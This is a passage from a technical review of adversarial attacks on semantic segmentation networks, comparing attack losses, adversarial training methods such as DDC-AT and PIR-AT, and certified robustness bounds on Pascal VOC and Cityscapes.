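Wang and colleagues give a real example of this imbalance from Cityscapes, where the side mirror of a nearby car covers about 2,000 pixels in one image and a whole car covers about 1,000 in another. *Small Objects Matters in Weakly-supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023) finds that, for the dog class of Pascal VOC, mIoU barely falls when a model loses small dogs but falls rapidly when it loses large ones.

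Halmosi and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes this worse, because models learn to protect large objects and give up small ones. They ran ten attacks at 8/255 on the UPerNet that Croce and colleagues had adversarially trained for Pascal VOC, and kept the most successful attack for each image and measure:

| Measure | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 92.8% | 71.8% |
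| Pixel accuracy without background | 86.4% | 53.0% |
| mIoU over the whole test set | 72.1% | 32.8% |
| mIoU per image, then averaged | 74.1% | 13.2% |

Under attack, many images individually have a very low mIoU, which isn't apparent from the mIoU over the whole test set. The UPerNet's per-image scores are distributed much like those of a PSPNet adversarially trained with SegPGD, yet mIoU over the whole test set is 32.8% for the UPerNet and 5.9% for the PSPNet. Halmosi and colleagues take this as a sign that the UPerNet protects large objects. They also show predicted maps in which small birds are missing completely and a large one is still partly labeled.

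The maps support the claim directly, though for only a couple of images. The 13.2% is weaker evidence, because the per-image score can fall sharply even when no objects are lost. In the supplement, two of the ten attacks leave 92.4% of pixels correct and an mIoU of 69.1% over the whole test set, almost as good as without an attack, but the average per-image score is 20.0%. Missing objects cannot explain that average, because an image with one object class still scores close to 50% if the object disappears and the background stays correct.

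Stray labels could explain the gap. Suppose an image contains background and a bird, each with an IoU of 0.9, and an attack adds a few pixels of seven classes absent from the image. If each of those classes gets an IoU of 0, the average falls from 0.9 to 0.2, while pixel accuracy barely changes. Wang and colleagues avoid this by leaving out every class absent from an image's true labels, even if the model predicts it. Halmosi and colleagues do not specify their rule for absent classes. Another possible explanation is that they scored clean and attacked images differently for this family of models. A UPerNet without adversarial training shows a similar gap under one of those two attacks, with 17.0% over the whole set and 9.3% per image, so adversarial training is probably not the only cause. A plot of accuracy against object size would test the claim better than either average.

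An attacker who wants to erase small objects can adapt the weighted loss by giving each pixel of class $s$ in image $i$ a weight of $1/N_{s,i}$, where $N_{s,i}$ is the number of pixels of that class in the image. This weight follows from applying the derivation of the bound to the IoU within one image. It would give the 500 pixels of the small bird half of the total weight in their image, compared with about an eighth under weights from the training set.

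### One pedestrian

A pedestrian who covers 1,000 pixels takes up 0.05% of a Cityscapes image, so erasing this person from the prediction barely changes the wrong-pixel count. It also barely changes mIoU over a whole test set, because pedestrians close to the camera account for most of the pixels in the class. Even the score for that single image can change little if a larger pedestrian stands in the foreground.

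Wang and colleagues propose an IoU for each separate object, for datasets whose labels tell one person from another. The correct and missed pixels of each object are easy to count, but a false pedestrian pixel belongs to nobody in particular. They divide the false pixels among the objects in proportion to size. If the image has $f$ false pedestrian pixels, and $c_k$ of the $S_k$ pixels of object $k$ are correct, the object scores

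$$\text{IoU}_k = \frac{c_k}{S_k + \frac{S_k}{\sum_j S_j}\,f}$$

If the predicted map labels no pixels as person, the person class gets an IoU of 0 for that image. This score has the same weight in the class average whether the person is small or fills half the image.

For a car that must brake, false pedestrians and missed pedestrians are different kinds of error. The share of true pedestrian pixels that the model labels correctly distinguishes them better than IoU does. In the opening example, this share is 100% when the model labels road as pedestrian and 0% when it labels pedestrians as road. Croce and colleagues use this class accuracy in their bound, so their loss is better suited to hiding people than its origin in mIoU suggests.

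Averages can still hide the worst failures, so Wang and colleagues also average only the lowest-scoring images for each class. On Pascal Context, a relative of Pascal VOC with more classes, their 15 models had an mIoU between 46% and 60% when averaged over images within each class. Without any attack, every model scored 0% on the worst 1% of images for each class.

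## How close do the best attacks come to the true maximum?

On two standard PSPNets with a budget of one colour level, the best attacks come within a fraction of a percentage point of the true maximum. The answer is much less certain for adversarially trained models, because it depends on a lower and an upper bound that researchers obtain in different ways. An attack gives the lower bound, since the true maximum is at least the number of pixels the attack makes the model mislabel. The upper bound comes from a certificate, which proves that certain pixels keep their correct labels under every permitted perturbation, so the maximum is at most the number of remaining pixels.

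At a budget of 1/255, TsallisPGD, the attack of Matyasko and colleagues, left 0.0% of pixels correct on a standard Cityscapes PSPNet and 0.1% on a standard Pascal VOC one. No certificate is needed to show that these results are close to the maximum, because an attack can't mislabel more than 100% of the pixels. At a quarter of that budget, the Pascal VOC model still has 32.4% of its pixels correct, and we can't tell from the attack alone whether a better one would flip them. The same uncertainty applies to a standard UPerNet for Pascal VOC even at 1/255, where the strongest attack of Croce and colleagues left 4.9% correct.

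### Keeping the worst result for each image

Croce and colleagues raise the floor by running several attacks. Their Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) works as follows:

1. Run APGD with radius reduction for 300 steps on masked cross-entropy.
2. Do the same with the class-weighted version of that loss, and again with the Jensen–Shannon loss.
3. For each image, keep whichever of the three perturbations leaves the fewest correct pixels.

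When the aim is a low mIoU, the greedy search from the previous section replaces step 3. An attacker with the true labels can count the wrong pixels and choose in the same way, so SEA is a real attack. It takes 900 steps per image instead of 300.

The table gives the percentage of pixels that stayed correct on their adversarially trained UPerNet for Pascal VOC.

| Attacks | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
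|---|---|---|---|
| Masked cross-entropy | 89.2 | 74.0 | 31.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 88.7 | 73.9 | 38.6 |
| Best of these two | 88.6 | 72.2 | 29.4 |
| SEA (all three losses) | 88.6 | 71.7 | 28.1 |

At a perturbation bound of 12/255, attacks with the Jensen–Shannon loss leave accuracy seven points higher on average than attacks with the masked loss. Yet running both and keeping the stronger result for each image lowers accuracy by another two points, so the Jensen–Shannon loss must be the stronger one on a fair number of images. The class-weighted loss targets mIoU, but it also produces some of the strongest perturbations for pixel accuracy.

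An ensemble's results also give a minimum for how far a weaker attack falls short of the true maximum. At 12/255, SEA's perturbations leave 28.1% of pixels correct on average, so masked cross-entropy is at least 3.4 points from the maximum. Plain cross-entropy, which left 53.1% correct in the tests of Matyasko and colleagues, is at least 25 points away. Bounding SEA's own shortfall would take a stronger attack or a certificate.

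### Six losses under one search

Matyasko and colleagues ran the broadest comparison that uses the same search method for every loss. They tested six losses, running each attack for 300 steps, on seven models at three budgets each, for a total of 21 settings. The models are a standard and a DDC-AT PSPNet for each of Cityscapes and Pascal VOC, and three of the adversarially trained models from Croce and colleagues. In each setting they ranked the attacks from 1 (fewest correct pixels) to 6, and they averaged the ranks across settings. The last two columns below are calculated from their published accuracies.

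| Attack | Average rank | Settings where it was best or tied | Average accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| TsallisPGD | 1.38 | 16 | 29.2% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 2.43 | 10 | 29.5% |
| CosPGD | 2.81 | 1 | 29.8% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 3.71 | 1 | 31.0% |
| SegPGD | 4.05 | 1 | 32.2% |
| Cross-entropy | 5.95 | 0 | 39.5% |

TsallisPGD's lead is smaller than its ranks suggest. The top three attacks are within 0.6 points of each other in average accuracy, while cross-entropy trails all of them by about ten points. TsallisPGD doesn't beat the best of the other five attacks by more than 0.8 points in any setting. Croce and colleagues found that the standard deviation of accuracy across repetitions with a single loss can be 0.4 points, so several of these settings could have a different winner if the experiment were repeated. A small but consistent lead over 21 settings still counts in TsallisPGD's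 favor, and it doesn't do badly in any of them.

TsallisPGD loses in five settings, all of them on PSPNets and all to masked cross-entropy. Its largest loss is on the DDC-AT model for Cityscapes at 1/255, where it leaves 4.1% of pixels correct and masked cross-entropy leaves 2.7%. CosPGD (3.0%) and the Jensen–Shannon loss (3.8%) also beat it there. On the models from Croce and colleagues, masked cross-entropy at best ties with TsallisPGD in each of the nine settings. TsallisPGD is therefore the better choice for those models if only one attack can be run, but on a PSPNet the two are about equally likely to be the stronger attack.

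Matyasko and colleagues did not rank their attack against SEA. The two papers share three models, and the table shows both papers' results for two of them. "Combined $q$" is the best result for each image over several fixed values of $q$.

| Model and budget | TsallisPGD | SEA | Combined $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, UPerNet, 4/255 | 88.7 | 88.6 | 88.6 |
| Pascal VOC, UPerNet, 8/255 | 72.8 | 71.7 | 71.2 |
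| Pascal VOC, UPerNet, 12/255 | 30.7 | 28.1 | 27.2 |
| ADE20K, Segmenter, 4/255 | 55.4 | 55.3 | 55.2 |
| ADE20K, Segmenter, 8/255 | 34.0 | 33.3 | 32.9 |
| ADE20K, Segmenter, 12/255 | 9.1 | 8.9 | 8.3 |

SEA is stronger than TsallisPGD in every row and on the third shared model, but it uses three times as many steps, so these results don't show that its losses are better. A fair comparison would run TsallisPGD three times per image and keep the best result.

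SEA and the combination of $q$ values, shown in the last two columns, have no loss in common, yet their results are within one point of each other everywhere. On Segmenter at 12/255, even that difference may not be meaningful, because the two papers' results for masked cross-entropy alone differ by 0.7 points. This agreement suggests that another change of loss would gain little on these models. It is weaker evidence about the true maximum, because both ensembles rely on APGD with radius reduction, and if that search misses a region of good perturbations, both will miss it.

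All seven models choose each pixel's label from a fixed list of classes. A promptable model such as SAM (Segment Anything Model) instead outlines whatever object the user points to. Attacks on such a model have to be scored differently, by the number of pixels wrongly placed inside or outside the outline, and the ranking above may not hold for them.

### Robustness that disappeared

Matyasko and colleagues say segmentation models were once believed to resist attack better than classifiers because early tests used attacks that averaged cross-entropy over the pixels. Their own results show that cross-entropy can make a model look more robust than it is, even with a modern search. On the standard PSPNet for Pascal VOC, cross-entropy leaves 48.1%, 23.1% and 13.2% of pixels correct at budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255, while TsallisPGD leaves 32.4%, 4.3% and 0.1%. A researcher with only the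 cross-entropy attack could conclude that the 13.2% left at the largest budget were pixels no attack within that budget could mislabel.

DDC-AT, an adversarial training method that Xu, Zhao and Jia introduced in 2021, also seemed to make models robust until Gu and colleagues tested it with SegPGD at 8/255. DDC-AT trains on an equal mix of ordinary and perturbed images and adds branches to the network during training.

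Croce and colleagues then attacked a DDC-AT PSPNet for Pascal VOC at 2/255. The model labelled 92.8% of pixels correctly without an attack, 7.1% under CosPGD, 3.9% under SegPGD and 0.2% under SEA. They describe SegPGD as still indicating robustness at this budget, which overstates the model's robustness, since SegPGD already makes it mislabel 96% of pixels. With four times the budget, SegPGD still leaves 2.1% correct, although SEA had already reached 0.2% at 2/255. When accuracy levels off above zero as the budget grows, that is a reason to distrust the attack.

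DDC-AT does offer some protection at very small budgets, as the accuracies under TsallisPGD show:

| Model | 0.25/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC PSPNet, standard | 32.4 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Pascal VOC PSPNet, DDC-AT | 67.0 | 28.1 | 2.3 |
| Cityscapes PSPNet, standard | 7.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Cityscapes PSPNet, DDC-AT | 62.9 | 27.3 | 4.1 |

On Pascal VOC, the attacker needs about twice the budget to do the same damage, and on Cityscapes about four times. Halmosi and colleagues dismiss such differences as practically insignificant because they are below the resolution of an 8-bit image. That seems right for anyone who wants a secure model, though the training clearly had some effect.

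### Ten attacks on 22 models

Halmosi and colleagues suspected that other claims would fail too, because adversarially trained segmentation models seemed to gain robustness without losing accuracy on clean images, whereas image classifiers usually have to trade one for the other. They attacked 22 adversarially trained models at 8/255 and kept the best of ten attacks for each image. Four of the attacks come from a version of SEA with four losses. Four more search for a small perturbation and then shrink it to the budget: ALMA prox, PDPGD, and Dense Adversary Generation with two step sizes. Halmosi's group designed the last two, which use the Adam optimiser. One maximises cross-entropy, and the other minimises the cosine of the angle between all of the image's logits, taken as one long list, and the list of true labels.

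These results are the percentage of pixels that PSPNets label correctly on Pascal VOC. "Half" and "all" refer to the share of training images that were perturbed.

| Training | No attack | Ten attacks | Ten attacks, without background |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT, half | 91.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD, half | 91.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| SegPGD, half | 88.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| PGD, all | 79.3 | 39.3 | 8.2 |
| SegPGD, all | 79.1 | 46.2 | 9.1 |

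Twelve of the 22 models were trained on a mixture that was half ordinary images, and none of the twelve kept more than 0.51% of its pixels correct. The two PGD rows differ only in the mixture, so the ordinary images seem to destroy the robustness. This may be because the network learns to tell the two kinds of image apart and treats them differently, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

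The scores make training on perturbed images alone look more effective than it is, because a model that labelled every pixel as background would score 74% under any attack. The two models in the last rows score only about 79% without an attack, and under attack they miss nearly all of the objects.

The original SegPGD-trained model may have been somewhat more robust than the near-zero result implies. Gu and colleagues reported an mIoU of 17.0% at 8/255 for a PSPNet trained this way, tested with 100 steps of SegPGD. Their model was not public, so Halmosi and colleagues trained their own, which is probably not a faithful copy. It reached an mIoU of 51.6% on clean images, against 74.5% for the original. Part of that gap comes from a change in scoring, because earlier papers averaged over overlapping crops and mirrored copies of each clean image. But the same change lowers the DDC-AT model's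 score by only about eight points.

Halmosi and colleagues conclude that no single attack dominates. Their cosine attack tends to do best on standard models, and the losses from SEA tend to do best on the most robust ones. Their general conclusion is sound, because the combined result is often well below the best single result. It is harder to tell which attack produced which results, because the same rows of numbers appear under different attack names in the main text and the supplement.

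### Robustness that has survived so far

The models from Croce and colleagues are the exception. Their training method, PIR-AT (Pre-trained ImageNet Robust Adversarial Training), starts from a backbone already adversarially trained as an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It then trains the whole segmentation model on perturbed images only. Each perturbation comes from usually five steps of PGD on cross-entropy, at a budget of 4/255.

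The starting point matters most when training is short. With two attack steps and 50 passes through the Pascal VOC training images, a UPerNet with an ordinary backbone kept 2.6% of its pixels correct at 4/255, and one with a robust backbone kept 86.7%. With five steps the contrast nearly disappears:

| UPerNet, five attack steps | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backbone, 50 passes | 91.9 | 86.7 | 65.3 | 22.0 |
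| Ordinary backbone, 300 passes | 92.8 | 88.6 | 71.5 | 23.7 |
| Robust backbone, 50 passes | 92.7 | 88.6 | 71.7 | 28.1 |

So the robust backbone mainly saves training time, although it also helps at 12/255. Architecture doesn't fully explain the difference in robustness either, since a PSPNet trained with PIR-AT, using the same kind of backbone as the DDC-AT model, still classified 50.6% of pixels correctly at 8/255, while the DDC-AT model classified none correctly.

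DDC-AT also looked robust until someone attacked it properly, so the obvious worry is that PIR-AT will go the same way. Three findings count against that. The first is the agreement between SEA and the combined $q$ values. Another is that the ten attacks of Halmosi and colleagues left 71.8% of pixels correct on the same UPerNet at 8/255, almost exactly the 71.7% that SEA had left. For a version with a larger backbone, the figures were 70.6% and 71.0%. The two teams scaled and cropped the images differently, so the match is a little lucky, but six additional attacks plainly did not break the model. (Halmosi and colleagues still deny that these models are significantly robust, mainly because of their low mIoU on individual images.)

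The third finding concerns gradient masking, in which a model resists attack only because its gradients are misleading. Perturbations computed on a similar model can expose this, since they don't depend on the target's gradients. Croce and colleagues tested their PIR-AT Segmenter for ADE20K, which labels 69.1% of pixels correctly without an attack, using perturbations computed on two other Segmenters. At 8/255, perturbations from a standard Segmenter left 68.6% of pixels correct, and those from an adversarially trained one left 63.1%. SEA, which used the target's own gradients, left 33.3%. If either transferred attack had beaten SEA, that would have suggested gradient masking. However, all of SEA's attacks use gradients, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge that it may overestimate the robustness of models that mask them.

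A slightly better gradient attack is therefore unlikely to reduce these models' pixel accuracy to zero at 8/255, but the evidence doesn't rule out that a very different attack could.

### A certificate for every pixel

An upper limit on how many pixels any attack can mislabel requires a proof. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) introduced SegCertify, which provides one for $l_2$ budgets. (This is a different Fischer from the one whose 2017 attack hid pedestrians.) SegCertify uses randomised smoothing, so it certifies the label that a model gives a pixel most often when random noise is added to the image, not the label from a single run.

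The difficulty is the number of pixels. The method estimates probabilities from samples, and each estimate may be wrong. If every pixel of a 512 by 256 image had a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, about 131 pixels would receive one. SegCertify limits the chance of even one false certificate anywhere in the image:

1. Choose a threshold $\tau$ above one half, such as 0.75.
2. Run the model on $n$ noisy copies of the image and count how often each pixel receives its most common label. (A few separate copies determine which label that is.)
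3. For each pixel, compute the probability of a count at least this high if the label's true probability were only $\tau$.
4. Sort these probabilities from lowest to highest. With $N$ pixels and a permitted error of $\alpha$, compare the first with $\alpha/N$, the second with $\alpha/(N-1)$, and so on, and stop at the first that is too high.
5. Certify the pixels that passed, and abstain on the rest.

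*Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) guarantees, with confidence $1-\alpha$, that the certified labels stay the same under every perturbation whose $l_2$ length is at most $R$. For randomised smoothing, $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise.

SegCertify keeps the number of copies manageable by abstaining on pixels that would need an enormous number, such as one whose most likely label has a probability of 51%. A pixel that receives the same label in all $n$ copies has a probability of $\tau^n$ in step 3. To pass the strictest comparison on a 512 by 256 image with $\alpha = 0.001$, it needs at least 65 copies when $\tau = 0.75$ and 178 when $\tau = 0.9$. Fischer, Baader and Vechev used 100 and 300 copies.

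With $\sigma = 0.33$, those thresholds give radii of 0.22 and 0.42. On Cityscapes images at a quarter of their usual width and height, SegCertify certified a correct label for 84% of pixels at the smaller radius and abstained on 9%, taking about 70 seconds per image. At the larger radius, it certified 82%, abstained on 12%, and took twice as long.

These results also give a lower bound on the true maximum. If the 84% figure counts abstentions as errors, then 7% of pixels have a certified label that is wrong, and no permitted perturbation can correct them. The true maximum for the smoothed model is therefore between 7% and 16% of pixels, a range obtained without running an attack. The range is narrow partly because the budget is tiny. A perturbation of length 0.22, spread evenly over the image, changes each colour value by less than a tenth of a level.

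### Why separate certificates overstate the damage

The number of pixels that SegCertify does not certify as correctly labeled gives an upper bound on how many an attack can mislabel, by assuming that a single perturbation can make them all wrong. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) calls this bound the naive collective certificate. It allows the attacker a separate perturbation for every pixel, as does the right-hand side of the sum-of-maxima inequality in the second section.

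If each pixel's certificate gives only a radius, requiring one perturbation for all pixels does not lower the upper bound on how many can be mislabeled. Suppose three pixels have certified radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and the budget is 0.3. A perturbation of length 0.3 exceeds the first two radii whatever its direction, so neither certificate applies and both pixels may flip. Computing a tighter bound requires knowing which parts of the image each pixel's label depends on.

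Schuchardt and colleagues had already used receptive fields for this in 2021, in *Collective Robustness Certificates*. They built their method for graph neural networks, which label the nodes of a network. For each prediction, it counts only the part of the perturbation that falls inside that prediction's receptive field. If two receptive fields don't overlap, the attacker has to divide the budget between them. The method gains nothing for models like PSANet, where every pixel's receptive field is the whole image.

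In 2022 they extended the idea to models in which distant colours matter, but less than nearby ones. They divide the image into a grid and smooth each cell's labels with a different noise pattern, weak near the cell and strong far from it. Let $\sigma_d$ be the noise level at colour value $d$. Dividing every colour value by its own $\sigma_d$ makes the noise uniform again, and the ordinary certificate then says that a pixel keeps its label while

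$$\sum_{d} \frac{\delta_d^2}{\sigma_d^2} < \Phi^{-1}(q)^2$$

where $q$ is the probability of its most common label, assumed to be above one half. A change far from the pixel, where $\sigma_d$ is large, uses up little of the allowance on the right.

Write $b_d = \delta_d^2$ for the budget spent on colour value $d$, $w_{n,d}$ for pixel $n$'s value of $1/\sigma_d^2$, and $\eta_n$ for its allowance. The number of labels that no single perturbation can change is at least

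$$\min_{b,\,t}\; \sum_{n} t_n \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_d w_{n,d}\, b_d \ge (1-t_n)\,\eta_n \;\text{ for all } n, \qquad \sum_d b_d \le \varepsilon^2$$

with every $b_d$ at least 0 and every $t_n$ either 0 or 1. Setting $t_n = 0$ gives pixel $n$ up as lost, which the constraint permits only if the attacker has spent enough on it. To bound pixel accuracy, the sum should run over the pixels that are correct before the attack.

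The two pixels from the second section with margins $1-\delta_1$ and $1-\delta_2$ show the effect. Each has a radius of 1, so with an $l_2$ budget of 1.2 the naive method counts both as lost. In the new form, flipping both pixels requires $b_1 \ge 1$ and $b_2 \ge 1$, but $b_1 + b_2$ can be at most $1.2^2 = 1.44$, so one pixel is safe. If each pixel also depends on the other's colour value with a weight of 0.1, flipping both requires a total of at least $2/1.1 \approx 1.82$, and one pixel is still safe. With a weight of 0.5, the required total drops to 1.33, which is below 1.44, and the guarantee is lost. The method therefore helps only when each pixel depends mostly on its surroundings.

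This is again a search for the largest set of linear inequalities that can all hold at once, and solving it exactly takes a lot of computation. For a 473 by 473 crop, it would have 894,916 variables. Schuchardt and colleagues treat all colour values in a grid cell alike and sort the allowances into bins. This reduces the number of variables to 606 for a grid of six cells and 100 bins. They also let $t_n$ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. That can only lower the minimum, so the guarantee is weaker but still valid.

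Sampling remains the main computational burden. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* reports that the method used 153,600 noisy copies of one Cityscapes image, about 15 times as many as SegCertify needs, and took 1,204 seconds. Schuchardt and colleagues report a better combination of accuracy and guarantees than earlier certificates, but note that the mathematics doesn't guarantee this advantage, because a model smoothed with uniform noise could in principle do better.

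### Limiting how far the logits can move

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* avoids sampling by building the guarantee into the network. It constrains the layers so that the logits for all pixels, taken as one vector, have a known Lipschitz constant $L$. A perturbation of $l_2$ length $\varepsilon$ can then move that vector by at most $L\varepsilon$.

Flipping a pixel with margin $m_n$ takes the least movement when the true class's logit falls by $m_n/2$ and its rival's rises by $m_n/2$, a movement of length $m_n/\sqrt{2}$. Different pixels have different logits, so the squares of these movements add up. The attacker can flip a set of correct pixels only if

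$$\sum_{n \in \text{set}} R_n^2 \le \varepsilon^2, \qquad R_n = \frac{m_n}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

The largest such set is easy to find by sorting the pixels by $R_n$ and taking the smallest first until the budget runs out.

This joint bound can be much tighter than separate certificates. If 100 pixels each have $R_n = 0.1$ and the budget is 0.3, the naive method counts all 100 as flippable. Under the joint bound, each flip uses $0.1^2 = 0.01$ of a total of $0.3^2 = 0.09$, so at most nine pixels can flip. Identical radii made the naive bound impossible to improve earlier, but they don't prevent an improvement here, because the constant limits the movement of all the logits together.

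The certificate is still pessimistic because it allows the attacker any movement of the logits up to the permitted length, including movements that no image could produce. In exchange, it takes less than a tenth of a second for a 1024 by 1024 pixel Cityscapes image, and the paper reports that it is about 600 times as fast as randomised smoothing with comparable guarantees.

### Both bounds for the same model

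These Lipschitz networks are the clearest case in which the maximum damage has both a lower and an upper bound for the same model and norm. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* tests how tight its worst-case certificates are by comparing them with strong $l_2$ attacks on the same networks. Any remaining gap could come from a weak attack or a loose certificate, and it is hard to tell which. The result does not carry over to ordinary networks, whose Lipschitz constants may be far too large for the same calculation to give a useful bound.

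The published attack on SegCertify used a much larger budget than the published certificates cover. Qu and colleagues attacked a SegCertify-protected model on Pascal VOC with an $l_2$ budget of 10 and left 22% of its pixels correct, compared with 95% on clean images. This doesn't contradict the certificates above, because 10 is more than 20 times the larger of the two certified radii.

Certificates fall even further short of the usual $l_\infty$ budgets. On a 512 by 256 image, a perturbation that moves every colour value by 8/255 has an $l_2$ length of 19.7, so a certificate would need that radius to cover the whole $l_\infty$ box. SegCertify's radius of 0.42 is 47 times too small. Formal verification can handle $l_\infty$ budgets directly, but verification competitions have included only simple segmentation networks with fewer than a million parameters, compared with 60 million in the UPerNet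 of Croce and colleagues.

An attacker can provably make that UPerNet mislabel at least 28.8% of the pixels on average at 8/255, based on the combined $q$ values. None of these papers gives an upper bound below 100%.
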